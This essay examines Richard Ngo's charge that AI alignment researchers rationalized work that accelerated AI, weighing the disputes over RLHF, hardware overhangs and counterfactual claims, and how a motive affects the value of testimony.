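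Ngo is especially suspicious of arguments about "overhangs". If AI research stalls while chips keep improving, companies can use all the spare hardware at once when research resumes, and AI might improve dangerously fast. Some people concluded that making progress early was safer. Ngo objects that they made this argument about whichever ingredient of progress they were working on, and assumed that a shortage of something else would slow AI down later.

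Ngo's strongest case is Altman. He recalls Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the overhang of computing power. He also recalls learning later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the overhang. Altman had also made the overhang argument in a blog post, so that half of the contradiction doesn't depend on Ngo's memory. But the case is evidence about one executive, and only weak evidence about the researchers.

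Ngo's evidence about the researchers is weaker. He recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Alignment researchers at all three leading companies then built large language models and applied reinforcement learning to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely believe that a model that learns mostly by imitating people, then does some reinforcement learning at the end, is safer than one that learns everything by trial and error.

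One commenter thought Ngo had also misjudged the overhang argument. Ngo wrote that doing things earlier usually lets people do more later. The commenter agreed but said the argument was about how fast AI progresses at a given level of ability. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, it arrives when there is less hardware, so people have more months to study it before something worse follows. Another commenter answered that the timing had worked out badly anyway, because AI seemed likely to start improving itself just as spending on hardware was rising fastest.

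Plain disagreement could explain much of what Ngo attributes to rationalization. As a third commenter pointed out, someone who expects AI to do most alignment research will be less concerned about faster AI progress than someone who expects people to do it. To distinguish rationalization from disagreement, one would look for researchers whose arguments changed when their jobs changed, or who kept a conclusion after its main argument had failed.

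### Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and so had no interest in what would go wrong with the method later. He hoped that making the simple version work would get people working on its failures.

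Christiano thought that fields usually advance by solving real problems one at a time. He also thought that if nobody had built RLHF, a warning that it would eventually fail would not convince most people. He added that much of the older alignment research dealt with problems RLHF already solves, and that more ambitious proposals need the same technical parts as RLHF.

He also answered the charge that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings danger closer. He wrote that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at that point, and that many other people would have developed it by the time it did. He thought avoiding it would create an overhang, because the public would underestimate AI for longer and then get a bigger shock.

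In a footnote that he says he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He put his effect at "a few tenths of a percent" over those years, or a few days, and called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.4% of four years is about three to six days.

The LessWrong user habryka gave a very different estimate in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that if one added up the effects people claim for OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and so on, the total should be "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%". The married couples' claims also added up to more than 100%,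 though by less. But a limit on the total doesn't determine how large RLHF's share was.

Habryka also remembered Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because otherwise more companies would already have been working on it. Habryka said this might be a false memory and suggested checking their old comments. Christiano's reply, under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, began "My position was and is", and said he had always thought someone else would probably develop the method. He thought Schulman's team would have developed it or something equally good. Both men were relying on memory, though some of their exchanges had been public.

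Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all, but finds it defensive. He complains that the original version did not mention ChatGPT, which is a fair criticism of an essay on the effects of RLHF published in January 2023. But the omission is weak evidence of evasion, because Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length as soon as habryka brought it up.

Christiano and Ngo's main factual disagreement is over Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect with only supervised training, meaning training on examples of good conversations. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained this way and one trained with RLHF, and described the difference as real but modest. Ngo points to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable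 numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

That comparison bears on Christiano's claim only if the larger model had supervised training. The sentence Ngo quotes from the announcement does not mention such training. He added it in brackets, citing a figure in the research paper, so it is worth checking that figure before repeating the comparison. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, told Ngo that the result was probably inflated because InstructGPT had learned from the raters' own preferences. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that it could bring the number "a long way down".

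### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he wrote that he kept agreeing with Christiano's decisions and would have made the same ones. He said that if those decisions had made things worse, he ought to change what he was doing. He wasn't convinced that they had, because Ngo counted the ways alignment research had sped up AI but treated its benefits as close to zero.

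Marks asked for a fuller account that would include three advantages of today's AI systems. They are capable enough to do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. They are also of some use for work with no clear right answer, including safety research. Marks could imagine AI developing without any of these advantages, and thought that building it from language models had probably helped with all three.

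Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to weigh the benefits against the costs because he didn't think anyone could reliably judge what would have happened otherwise. He accepted that this also kept him from showing that the costs were greater, and said he wasn't confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world. He argued that people who keep producing the opposite of what they set out to do should not be trusted with great power.

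Another commenter thought Ngo couldn't avoid estimating the harms and benefits, because the people he criticises mostly believed that speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal, but that the benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, he would have to say roughly how large each was.

Ngo proposed instead that the community treat an appeal to a hard-to-judge alternative history as rationalization by default, unless its author had already shown a lot of integrity. The commenter replied that this would rule out too much useful work. The rule would also be awkward for Ngo, who makes a claim about an alternative history himself. He writes that if companies had been trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

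### Two claims that people checked

Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, as Ngo quotes it, says that "the aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" started a destabilizing race. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. The passage is about GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to a footnote in Ngo's *What just happened?*, Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up the model.

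Christiano has a motive for this denial, since many of his colleagues now blame that scaling for the race. The denial is somewhat more credible because Ngo, one of his sharpest critics, reported it and believed it enough to correct a book that otherwise helped Ngo's own argument. But Ngo hadn't joined OpenAI by 2019, so he can't confirm it firsthand. Mallaby also quotes Irving's recollection that "we" decided to make the language models stronger, but it's unclear whom Irving meant by "we".

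Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there. That silence is very weak evidence, because employees rarely criticize their employer in public, even if they do so in meetings. An internal message from early 2019 would be much better evidence, and the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI showed that such messages can survive and become public.

Commenters also challenged Ngo's claim that Dario Amodei, unlike researchers who kept risky findings to themselves, was unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper. The 2020 paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. One commenter replied that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. Another had heard "from a well-placed source some years ago" that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo knew otherwise or was guessing from the list of authors.

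Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred his claim from the fact that Amodei led the team and was senior author. He still couldn't see how a paper would come out against the team leader's wishes, and he suspected that the source had been too kind to Amodei. But he withdrew the claim and marked the retraction in the text.

The evidence for a six-month delay is better than the evidence that Amodei opposed the paper. The delay, if the commenter is right, directly contradicts Ngo's words, and someone with OpenAI's records could confirm it. The story about Amodei's opposition is anonymous and at least second-hand. Ngo was still right to retract, because he had never had evidence of what Amodei wanted. Amodei's name would have been on the paper whether he pushed for publication or lost an argument about it. The retraction leaves open whether Amodei tried to stop the paper,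 so it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that he did.

### What a motive does to testimony

A motive to distort makes testimony less informative without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Christiano did and did not support scaling up GPT-2. If he did not, he would deny supporting it with, say, 95% probability. If he did, and had no reason to hide it, he might still deny it 60% of the time, perhaps through an honest failure of memory. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, and his denial raises the probability that he did not support it to 61%. With a strong motive to hide his support, he might deny it 80% of the time, which would lower the ratio to 1.2 and the probability to 54%.

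The motive makes the denial much weaker evidence, but the probability of innocence is still above 50%. A denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty people deny accusations more often than innocent people do.

Unlike a self-serving account, a statement against interest damages its author's own reputation or cause. It can be strong evidence because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. American federal courts admit these statements as an exception to the rule against hearsay if the witness is unavailable and a reasonable person would have made the statement only if they believed it.

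Marks made several statements against his own interest in his exchange with Ngo. He called the old arguments about overhangs "bad or half-baked in retrospect", although they had helped to justify work like his. He wrote that accelerating a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, which would not have helped Anthropic recruit. He also offered a test of his own motives. If he would be glad for every company to read his research, he probably wasn't doing it to help Anthropic win. He admitted that he had been publishing less, "which is maybe a bad sign".

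Ngo admits more about himself. Besides mentioning the old downvote that horrified him, he writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he flinched from the thought that Altman might not be sincere. He says he did no better than Christiano at criticising his employer. When a commenter gave him some credit for leaving OpenAI, he declined most of it, explaining that he left mainly because the team he worked with had broken up.

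These statements make it hard to believe that Ngo wrote his history simply to look good. They are better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right about his motives, which he is reconstructing years later. Whether a statement is against his interest also depends on who is reading, because a confession hurts him less than it seems to among readers who admire frank retrospectives. One commenter told him that his contrarian posts had won him a lot of status and upvotes, and that he might be following incentives as well.

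The same doubt applies to AI companies that warn about AI. Some people suspect that these warnings, which look like statements against interest, advertise how powerful the companies' products are. Axios noted that not everyone takes the industry's warnings at face value. It also cited a report from The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone his down. If that is true, his warnings hurt his standing with people he depends on, which makes the warnings more credible.

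Ngo also reconsidered his view because of a record that was awkward for his argument. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had once praised an RLHF paper. Someone else corrected this, saying that the paper was a later one that used human feedback to train a model to write summaries, and that Yudkowsky had mainly liked that its researchers measured how the method broke down under pressure. Ngo called the praise surprising and said it might move him from thinking that RLHF had gone wrong in a predictable way towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time".

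### Claims about what would have happened otherwise

Self-interest can most easily influence counterfactual claims, because nobody can check what would have happened. Christiano's estimate of a few days is one example. Others are the claim that AI would be safer now if researchers had started experiments earlier, which suits people who run experiments, and the reply that researchers would have learned nothing from those experiments, which suits people who didn't run any.

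A claim that a group made things worse means little unless its author says what the alternative was. Ngo says that the alignment community achieved the opposite of its aims. One commenter objected that this should mean the community did worse than if it had never existed, whereas Ngo's defenders were comparing it with a community that had refused all capabilities work. By that standard, one could accuse supporters of animal charities of harming animals whenever they spent time on something else.

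People can also discount harm and benefit differently. Another commenter called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to claim that the good effects of one's work would not have happened otherwise but the bad effects would have. Christiano comes close to this when he says both that he had to show RLHF worked, because most researchers thought it impractical, and that others would soon have developed it anyway. He could reply that the benefit came early, when few people were interested, and most of the commercial effect came later, when many were. That position is consistent, but supporting it requires dates for both the benefit and the commercial effect.

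How quickly others did the same thing independently is useful evidence about what might have happened. Habryka argued that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was almost two and a half years, so he understated his case. He overlooked Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF, but Irving led that project after moving from OpenAI. All three companies therefore got the method from the same small group of people.

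Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on Sparrow: "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." Hassabis had no reason to invent a mistaken prediction that he had made. His remark suggests that DeepMind would have started later without Irving's team. It doesn't show how much later, because any rival's success would have changed his mind, and Christiano could still be right about Schulman.

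The best evidence on the claim about earlier experiments is a prototype that was built too early. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls building it in mid-2017 to apply human feedback to a language model. It used an older kind of network than the transformers behind ChatGPT, and did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first such project in 2019. If the method struggled on the language models of 2017, it would hardly have done better on those of 2012. One prototype is weak evidence, however, and the same method worked well on games and simulated robots in 2017.

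Christiano also expects most effective safety work to come from studying systems that are close to dangerous, because only those will show the interesting failures. If he is right, very early experiments are less valuable. He isn't a neutral witness, since he uses this view to argue that slowing AI down early would have gained little. But he also believes that researchers learn more from building a simple method than from arguing about it, which is a reason to begin as soon as something works at all.

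Even a successful early experiment might not have made AI safer. RLHF began as safety research and helped make chatbots into products, so developing it earlier might have sped up both the safety methods and the race. One commenter argued that companies will solve any problem that visibly spoils their products, and that solving it sooner gives nobody extra time later. On this view, early researchers should have worked on dangers that companies would not notice. Someone pointed out in reply that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not alarming enough for the world to pause.

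People who withheld ideas can't easily prove that they had any. Kulveit says that in early 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable and decided not to write them up. The group got almost no credit, and anyone could claim the same. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of such an idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which hides the text but can later be used to prove that it existed. The author would then have a contemporaneous record of a decision not to publish. Another commenter had considered this and given up, because showing that an idea was any good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

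Researchers could test some of these claims now. To check whether ChatGPT needed RLHF, they could train two versions of a model of the same size and period, one with supervised examples alone and one with RLHF as well, and have people talk to both without knowing which is which. To check whether earlier experiments would have helped, they could restrict themselves to the networks and computers of 2012, look for safety problems and remedies, and see whether any carry over to current models. This test would favour the claim that the experiments should have started sooner, because the researchers would know what to look for, which nobody did in 2012. If they still found nothing useful, that would be strong evidence against the claim.
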